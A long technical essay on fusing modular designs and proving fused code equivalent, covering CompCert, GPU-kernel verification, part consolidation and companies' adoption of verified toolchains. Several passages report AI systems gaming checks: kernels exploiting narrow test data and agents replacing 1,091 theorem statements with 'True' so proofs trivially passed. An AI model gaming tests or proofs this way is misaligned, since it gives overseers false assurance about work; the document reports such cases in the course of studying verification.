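ROVER can also specialize a reusable module. For a small signal filter with inputs of 4 to 64 bits, it chose between three designs based on input width, reducing area by 15% on average. But it rewrites only the logic between registers, one stage at a time, so it doesn't move registers or change how a circuit divides its work into stages.

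### AI tools for chip design

*RTLScout* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites RTL and chooses how to synthesize it. The complete system reduced area and delay by 10–40% on four circuit blocks. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) describes a system in which some agents rewrite the RTL while others edit the synthesis algorithms themselves. An independent equivalence check is especially valuable in such a system because an error could come from either the new circuit or the new synthesis program.

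Most tools still work on one stage of design. Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026), in *LLMs in Digital EDA*, reviewed 46 systems and found few that coordinated decisions across stages. They cite one that did so by feeding results from physical layout back to earlier steps, which improved timing by 15–30% and area by 10–20%.

The review also shows the danger of relying on tests. In one study it cites, 44.2% of the designs that passed their tests failed formal equivalence checking. In another, a benchmark published in 2023, even working designs took up 11–38% more area than ones optimized by people, though current models may do better.

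Size is another obstacle. *AUTOGATE* (2026) concerns clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of a chip. Two earlier methods saved almost no power on NVDLA, a large open-source accelerator for neural networks. Analysing the power use of a whole design can take hours or days, so AUTOGATE does it once and then optimizes the modules that use the most power separately. This makes the search manageable but misses savings that span several modules.

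Some tools work in the other direction, such as *RTLREX* (2026), which uses a language model to help recover high-level RTL from a netlist. Resynthesizing the recovered code reduced area and delay by only about 1.2% on average, but a reviewer may care more about having readable code for a circuit that came without any.

### Letting one part do another's work

Mechanical engineers have a counterpart to fusion called function sharing. Karl Ulrich, whose distinction between modular and integral products appeared earlier, worked on it with Warren Seering, who supervised his thesis, *Computation and pre-parametric design* (Ulrich, 1988). Chakrabarti, in *A New Approach to Structure Sharing*, describes the procedure:

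1. Start with a design in which separate components provide the functions.
2. Delete one component.
3. Check whether the remaining components have properties that can do its work.
4. If they do, leave the component out. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat this for every component.

A simple accelerometer, for example, has a small weight on the end of a thin beam. When the device accelerates, the weight lags behind and bends the beam, and the amount of bending indicates the acceleration. Chakrabarti (2001) points out in *Sharing in Design* that in some accelerometers the beam provides both the inertia and the flexibility. Because the beam has its own mass, a designer could remove the weight.

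Whether the deletion is acceptable depends on the numbers. For a uniform beam of mass b and stiffness k with a weight of mass m at its tip, an acceleration a moves the tip by

(m + 3b/8) × a / k

If the weight is 10 grams and the beam 4 grams, removing the weight reduces the movement to 1.5/11.5, or 13%, of its former value. The lighter accelerometer meets the specification only if its electronics can measure such a small movement. The designer could make the beam more flexible, but that would change how quickly it responds. Unlike ROVER, which preserves every bit, function sharing preserves a function within stated limits.

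Chakrabarti notes that deleting components one at a time can miss savings that depend on each other. A joint change might make two components unnecessary even though neither could be removed alone. The number of combinations grows quickly. By one estimate he cites, a device that relies on a chain of n physical effects has 2^(n−1) possible patterns of sharing, but he thinks the true number is much larger because parts can share some properties and not others.

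His own program looks for duplicates instead. Its first design for a force sensor uses three crystals: one to turn the force into stress, one to turn the stress into electric charge, and one to turn the charge into a voltage. The program replaces all three with a single crystal that has the necessary properties.

### Why mechanical parts resist modular specifications

Whitney (2002) argued in *Physical Limits to Modularity* that mechanical products will never be as modular as digital chips, mainly because mechanical products carry significant power. In a chip, only the logical meaning of a signal matters, so designers can suppress unwanted effects. For example, a circuit might treat anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as 0, so a small disturbance disappears at the next gate. Designers can't suppress errors this way in a jet engine. The rotor has to be balanced to within about 0.01% or it will break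 apart, and vibration, heat and wear can involve as much power as the engine's intended function.

Connecting mechanical parts also changes how they behave. A propeller loads the turbine that drives it, so engineers have to design the two to match. They can test a part in isolation but have to test it again in the complete system. Logic gates draw almost no power from one another, so a gate works much the same in any circuit.

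A mechanical part usually has several functions. A car's automatic transmission case, for example, carries loads, holds fluid, reduces noise and keeps the gears and shafts in position. Whitney argued that using a separate part for each function would make mechanical products too big, heavy or wasteful of energy.

These arguments are a problem for the approach of reviewing a modular specification and then shipping an integral product. A stick-figure diagram of the transmission is easy to review and correctly describes its gears and shifting strategy. But it leaves out torque, heat, wear and noise, so a transmission could match the diagram and still fail within a week. A complete specification would have to list every side effect that matters, and engineers may discover some only when they test the product.

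Chips differ from physical products partly because of design choices. According to Whitney, until about 1980 chip designers shaped individual devices to fit the available space. They then moved to standard devices on a grid, which uses space less efficiently but makes much more complex chips possible. This gave up some integral performance in exchange for parts that behave predictably. Whitney acknowledged, though, that packing devices very densely can cause heat problems that appear only in the complete chip.

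### What tolerance analysis and simulation can establish

Engineers can still prove some properties of a physical design. Tolerance analysis calculates whether parts will fit together despite small errors in manufacture. Suppose four parts, each 24.9 ± 0.1 mm long, have to fit end to end into a space of 100.0 ± 0.2 mm. The nominal gap is 0.4 mm, but in the worst case the errors add up to

0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 mm

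Some sets of parts therefore won't fit. If the errors are independent, the usual statistical estimate of the total error is √(0.2² + 4 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.28 mm, so most sets will fit. Suppose a designer replaces the four parts with one that is 99.6 ± 0.1 mm long. If the factory can make this longer part just as precisely, the worst-case error falls to 0.3 mm and every part within tolerance fits.

The calculation leaves out heat expansion and wear unless an engineer includes them. Simulation has the same limitation on a larger scale. It can show that the stress in a part stays below a limit for a given material, shape and set of loads. Whitney objected that fatigue, cracks and corrosion can depend on details too small to model or even detect. His lecture notes still taught that models would miss some important effects (Whitney, 2006). Computers have become much faster since then, but an engineer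 still has to decide which effects to simulate.

Simulation and tolerance analysis can support a claim that an integral product meets a list of requirements, but they can't show that it preserves everything that mattered in the modular version, because nobody has a complete list of those things.

### Replacing twenty parts with one

In a well-known case of part consolidation, GE replaced about 20 separately made parts in the LEAP jet engine's fuel nozzle with a single 3D-printed one, which it reported weighed 25% less. The one-piece nozzle needs no joints between those parts, so it has fewer places to leak and takes less work to assemble. But printing also allowed GE to change the shape of the fuel passages, so consolidation alone may not account for the whole weight saving.

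Weight savings in cars are similarly hard to attribute. The LIGHT-eBODY project, which included Ford and Volkswagen, made the body of an electric car 68 kg lighter and built the battery pack into the structure. But ika RWTH Aachen, a German vehicle research institute, attributes the weight saving to a better mix of materials.

Consolidation also makes inspection and repair harder. An inspector can examine 20 parts before assembly, but passages inside a printed nozzle may be visible only with a method such as X-ray tomography. If one passage is damaged, a mechanic may have to replace the whole nozzle. Chakrabarti likewise expects products with shared parts to be lighter and easier to assemble but harder to diagnose and adjust.

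## Proving that the fused version does what the modular one specified

A fused program can be as hard to inspect as a one-piece fuel nozzle. Unlike the nozzle, it has a modular original with exactly defined behaviour, so a developer can try to prove that the fused program behaves like the original. The proof can cover either the fusing tool or a single program it produced.

### Proving the tool or checking its output

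CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, is the best-known example of proving the tool. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, states the property to prove. For every source program S and compiled program C,

if Compile(S) = C, then C refines S

A single proof of CompCert's correctness covers every program that anyone later compiles with it. The theorem allows the compiler to stop with an error message instead of producing code, so a compiler that always failed would also satisfy it.

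The guarantee applies only if S has no undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Leroy made this exception to allow useful optimizations. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler that removes the division also removes the crash. A developer who fuses C modules with such a compiler therefore has to show separately that the modules never do anything undefined.

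The proof of CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, also covers the compiler's machine code, because its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant. CompCert's users have to trust a separate, unverified compiler to turn CompCert's source code into a working program.

**Translation validation** leaves the tool unproved and compares each output with its source. The validator has to satisfy

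if Validate(S, C) = true, then C refines S

Alive2 turns LLVM code from before and after an optimization into formulas, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the new code does something the old code did not allow. It follows loops for only a limited number of iterations, so it can miss errors that appear later. Since equivalence is undecidable in general, any validator also has to reject some correct programs.

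Leroy showed that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives the same guarantee as a proved compiler. If the validator rejects an optimization, the compiler can keep the code it had before. CompCert uses a validator when it assigns variables to the processor's registers. Unproved code does the hard work of finding a good assignment, and the validator can check it easily because it mainly has to confirm that no two variables share a register while the program still needs both.

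### A proof for one small optimization

Compilers often produce instructions that only jump to another instruction. An optimization called branch tunneling skips them:

```
original                      after tunneling
1: x = x + 1, go to 2         1: x = x + 1, go to 4
2: go to 3                    2: go to 4
3: go to 4                    3: go to 4
4: return x                   4: return x
```

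Nothing reaches lines 2 and 3 any more, so a later step can delete them.

Let D(n) be the line that the program reaches from line n by following jumps. Here D(1) = 1, and D(2), D(3) and D(4) are all 4. Leroy's proof relates the states of the two programs. When the original is at line n, the new program is at line D(n) with the same values in its variables. The proof then shows that every step preserves this relation:

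- If D(n) = n, both programs are at the same line and run the same instruction on the same values. The original continues at some line m and the new program at D(m), so the relation still holds.
- If D(n) ≠ n, line n is a jump to some line m, and D(m) = D(n). The original moves to m while the new program waits, and the relation still holds.

The proof must also rule out the new program waiting forever in a single state, which would satisfy the second case at every step if the original ran forever without output. It does this by counting the jumps still to come (two at line 2, one at line 3). The count falls each time the new program waits, so the program can't wait forever. For a line that jumps to itself, Leroy defines D so that the new program loops too.

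The argument shows that the new program can do whatever the original does. Refinement requires the converse, that the new program does nothing else. The converse holds because the compiled program is deterministic, so its only possible behaviour for given inputs is the one the proof has already matched.

CompCert chains together many steps like this one, each with its own proof. This modularity makes it easier to verify, even though it is a tool for merging modules. Leroy first tried to combine tunneling with the step that puts instructions in their final order, but the combined proof was harder than expected, so he separated them.

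### CompCert's speed compared with GCC

In 2009, Leroy reported that CompCert's code was about 7% slower than GCC's at its first optimization level and 12% slower at its second. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, compared more recent versions. These ratios follow from their measurements:

| Program | CompCert's running time relative to GCC 15.2 |
|---|---|
| 29 small test programs (average) | 1.26 |
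| SQLite (database) | 1.01 |
| Zstd (compression) | 1.39 |
| NAB (molecular modelling) | 1.52 |
| LBM (fluid simulation) | 1.54 |
| TeaLeaf (heat conduction) | 1.59 |
| Neutron (particle transport) | 2.19 |

The figures for the six named programs come from single runs, so small differences mean little. But the gap is clearly larger for numerical programs, which spend much of their time in loops. CompCert does few loop optimizations and has no automatic vectorization, which processes several numbers with one instruction.

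Each new optimization needs its own proof, and loop optimizations tend to need difficult ones because they copy or reorder many steps. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes verified optimizations for CompCert that avoid repeated calculations and move unchanging ones out of loops. On a Kalray processor, code compiled by CompCert with these optimizations and loop unrolling took about 4% longer to run than code compiled by GCC 7.5 at its second optimization level on one matrix routine, but 40% longer on another numerical routine.

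AI agents can now do some of this work. Wang and colleagues first used agents to port CompCert from Rocq, formerly called Coq, to Lean. They then gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours of working time to improve the new version. The model added loop unrolling and two other optimizations, and proved them correct. One of them reorders neighbouring instructions. Its proof has to handle the point where the original and optimized programs have each run a different one of the two instructions, and show that the programs agree again once each has run both.

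Compared with the original CompCert, the improved version reduced running time by 11.7% on the small programs and 6.9% on the larger ones. On a logarithmic scale, that closes about 55% of the gap to GCC on the small programs but only about 14% on the larger ones. These figures may be optimistic, because the agent tuned its optimizations on the same programs. But the result suggests that CompCert lacked these optimizations because of the work of proving them, not because verification ruled them out.

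### Certifying code from any source

Because a validator only compares two programs, it can in principle also certify an integral design that an AI system wrote from scratch, even if no tool could derive that design from the modules. Validators for compilers can rely on the output resembling the source, and the compiler can supply hints about which parts correspond. A design written from scratch may not resemble the modules, which makes the proof harder to find. Hickey's solution is to have AI agents write the proof too.

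Most research on checking fused code against its modular specification has used GPU kernels, because AI systems write many of them and ordinary PyTorch code can serve as the specification. Developers usually compare a new kernel with PyTorch on random inputs, which can miss serious errors. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel that returned its input unchanged passed and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

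Repeating the tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1 changed the results for 14% of the 250 problems. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of that fall came from giving PyTorch a faster standard setting, and only a small part came from the errors. An audit of 453 kernels that passed the wider tests and beat PyTorch found four that still exploited the test data.

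Random tests can miss errors even when nobody is exploiting the tests. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that fuses two steps, taking minimums and adding them up. Its loop stops one iteration early, so it adds up only half the values. The next step is GELU, a function that maps large negative numbers to almost zero. Typical sums are so negative that GELU returns nearly the same result for the partial sum as for the full one. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the error never exceeded 0.0005, and the test allowed 0.01.

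Biberstein and colleagues choose one position in the output and use a solver to check whether the two programs agree there for every possible input. They applied this method to 6,988 kernels that had passed ordinary tests. The method found errors in 600 (8.6%) and showed that 1,646 were correct at every position, if floating-point numbers are treated as exact. For the rest, it checked only some positions, ran out of time or couldn't analyze the code.

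### Proofs for whole GPU kernels

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, go further and produce a proof that Lean can check. For a kernel K and a PyTorch specification S, the theorem is:

For every input x and every starting state that contains x, K finishes without a fault and its output equals S(x).

People review the formal model of the processor, the meaning of each instruction and the formal version of S before any kernel exists. After that, they don't have to read the kernel or its proof.

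The proof has three parts. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, but the model runs them one after another. This gives the right answer only if threads don't interfere, so LARK first has to prove that they don't. If W(i) and R(i) are the memory locations that thread i writes and reads between two synchronization points, the condition for any two threads i and j is

W(i) ∩ W(j) = ∅ and W(i) ∩ R(j) = ∅

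An agent then rewrites the long list of instructions as loops and short segments, and proves that the rewritten version computes the same thing. Finally, agents prove that the segments compute what PyTorch specifies. Rewriting the instructions adds a step but makes the proof easier overall. For a FlashAttention kernel, a proof without segments used 29% more tokens.

For twelve single-operation kernels, the model GLM 5.3 completed ten proofs in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, and nine in CUDA. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all five proofs for more complex kernels, including FlashAttention. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels that contained a deliberate error.

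LARK then certified nine of ten kernels from widely used open-source projects. It rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel from the llm.c project, because one thread can read a memory cell while another is writing to it. The reading thread discards the value, so the output is still correct and comparing outputs would not reveal the problem. The researchers first had to adapt the kernels, which slightly changed the meaning of nine of the ten, for example by treating 64-bit indexes as 32-bit ones. The theorems apply only to the adapted versions.

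LARK does not yet support several features that fast kernels often use, including asynchronous copying and 8-bit numbers. Its model also assumes unlimited memory, so a certified kernel could still write outside the memory that a real program has reserved for it.

### Exact numbers or exact bits

LARK's theorem assumes exact arithmetic. It therefore applies to FlashAttention's rescaling but not to rounding errors, which the researchers leave to tests.

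Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, instead require the same floating-point result as the specification. They use Lean to compare results and a second tool, VerCors, to check that threads don't interfere and that memory accesses stay within bounds. Two AI models each had five attempts at 30 kernels:

| Kernels that passed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
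|---|---|---|
| Same result as the specification | 30 | 18 |
| Thread and memory safety | 23 | 23 |
| Both | 22 | 11 |

The comparison found differences that a proof about exact numbers would miss. One kernel replaced a number with zero only if it was less than zero, so it returned floating-point negative zero unchanged, while the specification returned ordinary zero. Another used a maximum function that ignores invalid values, whereas the specification passes them on so that later code can detect them.

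The exponential function has no exact floating-point definition in Lean, so Browne and colleagues treat it as an unknown function that both programs share. The proof therefore can't use the rule that e^(a+b) equals e^a × e^b, which does not always hold after rounding. FlashAttention depends on this rule, so their method could not prove it equivalent to ordinary softmax code. Fused kernels like this need a proven limit on the rounding error, which neither system provides.

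### The falling cost of proof

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the classic example of how much work verification used to take. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. According to Wang and colleagues, the first version of CompCert had 42,000 lines and took about three person-years.

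The port to Lean took one expert six weeks. Agents reconstructed 4,908 proofs, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. But the agents had an existing proof to follow, so the port is weaker evidence of how much effort it takes to verify something new.

New proofs have become easier to produce too. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length in its title. Claude derived the formal specifications from existing tests, which feed a library random data to try to make it crash. РБК-Украина's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* says the proofs cover 239 entry points and that the work uncovered bugs that ordinary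 testing had missed for years.

These proofs are narrower than seL4's. They apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs in a simplified model of Linux, under the inputs and assumptions stated in each proof. They also mainly show that the code does not fail in certain ways, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the code meets its specification. An image decoder that always returned a black square could pass a proof that it never crashes, so proofs of this kind would not be enough to certify a fused program.

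Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit AI well because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. But the checker does not test whether the theorem being proved is the intended one. During the port of CompCert, agents replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove, and the software still compiled. Other agents found the problem by comparing the new statements with the originals.

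### What an equivalence proof leaves out

A fused version certified by a proof keeps any mistakes in the original modules, as Ensemble's fast paths do. It can also have new problems, because the proof covers only the behaviour in its formal model. Leroy's model of CompCert defines a program's behaviour as its inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, crashes or runs forever. The model leaves out time and power use and assumes unlimited memory, so a compiled program that needs more memory than the source might suggest could run out and crash without contradicting the theorem. This matters for optimized code, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct GPU kernels needed more memory at their peak than PyTorch did.

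Timing can also reveal secrets. This code compares a password with a user's guess:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to length - 1:
    diff = diff or (password[i] xor guess[i])
return diff == 0
```

A secure password check looks at every character even after finding a difference. A version that stopped at the first difference would be faster and return the same answers, but it would take longer when more of the first characters were right, so an attacker could work out the password one character at a time. The faster version would still pass an ordinary equivalence proof. To rule it out, the specification has to include timing in some form. Gilles Barthe and colleagues did this in 2020, when they proved that a modified version of the CompCert compiler preserves this kind of protection.

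Physical effects are harder to include in a proof. A fused program may keep more of the processor busy at once and draw more power, and it may access memory in a different pattern. On some memory chips, reading the same rows many times in quick succession can change bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory works perfectly can't rule out such errors.

Reviewers can still find some hazards that no written rule covers by reading the modular version. Suppose a reviewer notices that the modular version of a pump controller closes a valve before stopping the pump, which could burst a pipe. If the commands are part of the visible behaviour, the fused program sends them in the same order, so the program that will ship has the same problem.

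To show that the fused program does what the modular one specified, a proof must compare it with the whole modular program. A proof of selected properties gives less assurance. In Leroy's example, the specification asks for a prime number, the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. Both programs meet the specification, but a reviewer who read the source would wrongly expect the compiled program to print 7.

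Reading the modules can mislead a reviewer about behaviour outside the model. For example, a module might overwrite a password in memory after using it. If nothing reads that memory again, an optimizer can delete the overwrite without changing any output, and the reviewer would believe the password was gone when it was still in memory. The modules do show which data is secret and which delays might be dangerous, so the developer can add these requirements to the specification or test the fused program for them directly.

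## Who has adopted verified toolchains, and what they paid for

Companies that use verified code in products provide some evidence of how much assurance is worth to them. The evidence is indirect, because a company can have several reasons to adopt a verified tool. Let A be the value it places on assurance itself, C the value of any credit a regulator gives for a proof, G the value of any gain in speed (negative for a loss), and P the full cost of adopting the tool. A company that follows its own interest adopts the tool only if

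A + C + G ≥ P

An adoption is therefore strong evidence about A only when the company got neither regulatory credit nor extra speed.

### Aircraft

The DO-178C standard sets out how developers must verify civil aviation software. Moy and Ledinot (2013) wrote in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects under the standard's predecessor could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. RTCA's DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), lets developers replace some tests with proofs.

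Developers who rely on tests have to measure how much of the code the tests run. Those who use proofs have four other tasks instead:

- Prove that the code meets each requirement, and justify every assumption.
- Show that the requirements specify an output for every input.
- Show that no output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on.
- Review the code for parts that serve no requirement.

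Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380, A400M and A350. According to Moy and Ledinot, this took less effort overall, particularly because it made maintenance easier. But *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a conference presentation, notes that persuading the authorities to accept proofs for the A380 was not trivial.

A proof about source code is useful only if the compiler preserves the property that was proved. Airbus traditionally dealt with this by turning off compiler optimization. Its engineers specify flight control laws in SCADE, a graphical language, by connecting standard blocks such as filters and additions. A code generator turns these diagrams into C. Without optimization, the compiler translates each type of block into one of a few fixed patterns of machine code, so engineers can test the patterns instead of every program. Airbus's generator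 is qualified, which means the authorities accept the evidence about how its developers built and checked it, but qualification does not require a machine-checked proof.

The unoptimized program loads each block's inputs from memory and stores its output there again. An optimizing compiler can keep these values in the processor's registers, which removes part of the cost of crossing module boundaries. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, compared compilers on about 2,500 files from a realistic prototype:

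| Compiler | Worst-case running time (unoptimized = 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary compiler, no optimization | 100 |
| CompCert | 88.0 |
| Ordinary compiler, full optimization | 81.6 |

CompCert closed about 63% of the gap between unoptimized and fully optimized code on a logarithmic scale.

In a larger test on about 3,600 files, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues found an average reduction of 10.6% (*Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*). They marked the inputs and outputs of every block as observable events, so CompCert's proof guaranteed that the optimized program went through the blocks in the same order and with the same values. This could keep tests of individual blocks valid. Most of the gain therefore seems compatible with preserving the inner interfaces.

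AbsInt, which sells the verified compiler CompCert, says that Airbus uses it on undisclosed projects. The first certification credit under DO-178C for using a compiler came in early 2026, for an onboard computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two turboprop airliners. According to AbsInt's announcement, in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, proofs about source code can now replace some tests of the machine code. The CompCert project describes the qualification, which came 18 years after the compiler's first public release, as a huge effort.

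### Nuclear control systems

MTU makes diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear power plants, and it qualified CompCert for their control software in 2017. The new compiler replaced an existing expense. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) explain in *CompCert* that new bugs occasionally appeared in MTU's previous compiler, and that MTU had to evaluate each one and sometimes change the code. Once the supplier ended standard support for a version, MTU had to pay it to check for known bugs or qualify a newer version.

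CompCert cut worst-case processor load by about 28% and stack memory use by about 40% compared with the old compiler, which MTU had run without optimization. AbsInt employees wrote the paper with MTU engineers and CompCert's developers, so it isn't an independent assessment.

Engineers program Framatome's TELEPERM XS platform, which runs safety systems in nuclear plants, by connecting pre-qualified blocks in a diagram. A generator turns the diagram into C code that the engineers are not allowed to edit. An independent program then checks that the code contains the same blocks and signals as the diagram, and that the code runs each block before those that depend on it. CompCert compiles the code.

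This choice reduced speed. The generated code often contains thousands of small copying operations in a row. Kreckel and Bérard (2026) report in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* that CompCert's code for these operations was about twice as large and slow as GCC's. They have since developed an optimization, proved correct, that merges neighbouring copies. On code from a reactor protection system, it made these sections 1.9 times as fast, which is about the same speed as GCC's code.

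### Cryptography in browsers and the cloud

Firefox 57, released in 2017, included verified code for Curve25519, an algorithm that two computers use to agree on a secret key. The code came from HACL*, a library that its developers prove correct in the language F* and translate into C. Mozilla (2017) called the new code almost 20% faster, but its figures (19,500 operations per second, up from 15,100) amount to a 29% increase. Mozilla later added verified encryption algorithms and a 32-bit version of Curve25519 from a second project, Fiat-Crypto (Mozilla, *Performance Improvements via Formally Verified Cryptography in Firefox*).

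Mozilla wanted more confidence in an old library with a lot of legacy code. *HACL\*, in Mozilla Firefox* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2018) lists a complete redesign and more hiring among the options Mozilla had before it decided to add verified code step by step. According to *Shipping (some) HACL*, an engineer's account, the code had to meet several conditions to be accepted. It had to be correct and readable, run on every supported platform or have a fallback, and not reduce performance.

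Google was less strict about speed. Fiat-Crypto generates arithmetic code for cryptography together with a proof that it is correct. In December 2017, Google used it for the P-256 elliptic curve in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome and Android. Erbsen (2017), in *ec/p256.c*, measured the effect in operations per second:

| Operation | Old code | New code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, 64-bit server | 9,175 | 9,040 | −1% |
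| Key exchange, 32-bit phone | 241 | 146 | −40% |
| Signing, 32-bit phone | 435 | 475 | +9% |

The difference on the server was within measurement noise. Erbsen attributes the 40% loss to the new code's constant running time, which guards against timing attacks like the one on the password check. Google kept the old code for checking signatures on 32-bit devices, because the new code would have reduced throughput by 60%. Checking a signature involves no secret, so constant running time has little benefit there.

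Amazon began its s2n-bignum library in 2018, according to *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS* (Kostic, Becker and colleagues, 2024). The library's developers write assembly code for particular processors and prove it correct. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* reports 33–94% more RSA signatures per second on Amazon's Graviton2 processor. Slides from AWS (2024) report a 98% gain for Curve25519.

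The RSA gain came from a better multiplication algorithm, vector instructions and careful tuning, all of which programmers could have used without a proof. The proof made the new code easier to release. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, writes that such optimizations previously often required months of review.

Some companies have also hired outsiders to verify code. Galois' *The Impact of Provable Security* describes work on cryptography for Amazon since 2015 and for the blockchain company Supranational from 2020. These contracts are relatively direct evidence that companies will pay for verification, but their prices are not public.

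### Access control, network packets and operating systems

Amazon has also replaced the program that decides whether each request to its cloud services is allowed. The new program had to behave like the old one, so its developers wrote a formal specification of the existing behaviour and proved that the new code met it. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (2025) reports that they took four years and that the program handles a billion requests per second. Cook reports that they then removed redundant work and unnecessary memory use, repeating the proofs after each change. The new program is 50% faster than the old one, and no customer noticed the switch.

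Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, provides a weaker guarantee. Its developers proved properties of a model written in Lean, but they only test whether the Rust program that users run matches that model. Amazon launched a service based on Cedar in November 2022, and the guarantee was enough for other companies to adopt the language too, including Cloudflare and MongoDB, according to InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF Sandbox* (2026). The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry group for open-source cloud software, accepted the project in October 2025.

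Microsoft uses EverParse to generate verified code that checks incoming data. In Windows and the Azure cloud, this code checks the network packets that pass through the Hyper-V virtual switch, where a malicious virtual machine could otherwise attack the host. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) justifies this approach on the grounds that hand-written code for this task inevitably contains errors that lead to vulnerabilities.

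The seL4 kernel has had fewer prominent users. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a project that ran it on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built part of its vehicle operating system on it. The helicopter was a publicly funded demonstration, so NIO's use is better evidence of commercial demand.

### What were they paying for?

These adoptions have three possible explanations: companies value assurance itself, they want regulatory credit, or they adopt verified code when it doesn't slow them down. This table covers the cases with a published effect on speed:

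| Adopter | Regulated safety system | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| MTU | Yes | Faster than the old build |
| Framatome | Yes | One code pattern slower than with GCC |
| Firefox, Curve25519 | No | Faster |
| BoringSSL, P-256 on servers | No | About the same |
| BoringSSL, P-256 key exchange on 32-bit phones | No | Slower |
| Amazon, cryptography | No | Faster |
| Amazon, access control | No | Faster |

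Regulation explains much of CompCert's use. AbsInt says that CompCert's code is usually twice as fast as GCC's without optimization but 20% slower than GCC's at optimization level 3. Companies that had to turn optimization off gain speed by switching to CompCert, while most others would lose it. The users described above all work in aviation or nuclear energy. SCADE also fits this explanation, because its users can get credit for a qualified generator without a proof that it is correct.

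Regulation can't explain the use of verification in the browsers or in Amazon's access control. Amazon's cryptographic library is validated under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, but that standard doesn't require a proof of correctness. Airbus is a mixed case because it used proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed, but as an approved alternative to testing.

The third explanation fits most of the unregulated cases, and Mozilla made it an explicit condition. But speed alone doesn't explain why these companies wanted proofs, since they could have written faster code without them. Amazon wanted both speed and assurance, because the proofs let it release optimizations it would otherwise have considered too risky or had to review for months.

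### Who accepted slower code?

Airbus accepted the clearest slowdown before it had a verified compiler. In the first experiment, the program's worst-case time was about 23% longer without optimization than with full optimization. Airbus accepted this because it wanted machine code that engineers could trace back to the source and test, and because it had to satisfy a regulator.

Framatome accepted code that was twice as slow for one common pattern, though the slowdown for the whole program was probably smaller. Framatome's control programs typically run once every 50 milliseconds, and finishing early has little value if each run already meets its deadline.

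Google's 40% loss means each key exchange on the 32-bit phone took about 1.65 times as long. This is the largest loss an unregulated adopter accepted. In return, Google got protection against timing attacks, though unverified code could also provide that.

Amazon offers the cleanest example. An automatic tool called SLOTHY found a better order for the instructions in its RSA code. For 3,072-bit keys, this raised the improvement over the original code from 33% to 46%, but the developers held the faster version back because they found it difficult to verify. They therefore gave up

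1.46 / 1.335 − 1 ≈ 9%

of extra throughput for the sake of a proof. This may have been only a delay, and the released version was still much faster than the old one. Amazon also lists SLOTHY among the techniques behind its faster Curve25519 code, so verifying the tool's output isn't always an obstacle.

### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Public money paid for many of the proofs. The French research institute Inria developed CompCert, and a French public grant supported the first Airbus study. HACL* came from Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, and Fiat-Crypto came from MIT. Mozilla and Google therefore didn't have to pay the full cost of proving the code they adopted, so their adoption doesn't show that they would have paid it.

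The components are also unusually suitable for verification. *Shipping (some) HACL* describes them as relatively simple, self-contained and unlikely to change much. A company might pay to verify such code but not a product that changes every week.

Successful adoptions are easier to find than failures because companies rarely announce abandoning or rejecting a tool. Successes can also go unreported. Harrison (2025), who worked on verification at Intel before joining Amazon, notes that the Intel work was never public. Without sales figures or contract prices, we can't estimate total demand or compare it with spending on ordinary testing.

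### Verified code that people don't read

Mozilla asked for code that had a proof and that people could inspect. Its reviewers had empty branches removed from the generated C and variables given better names, but they still accepted code they would have rejected if a person had written it.

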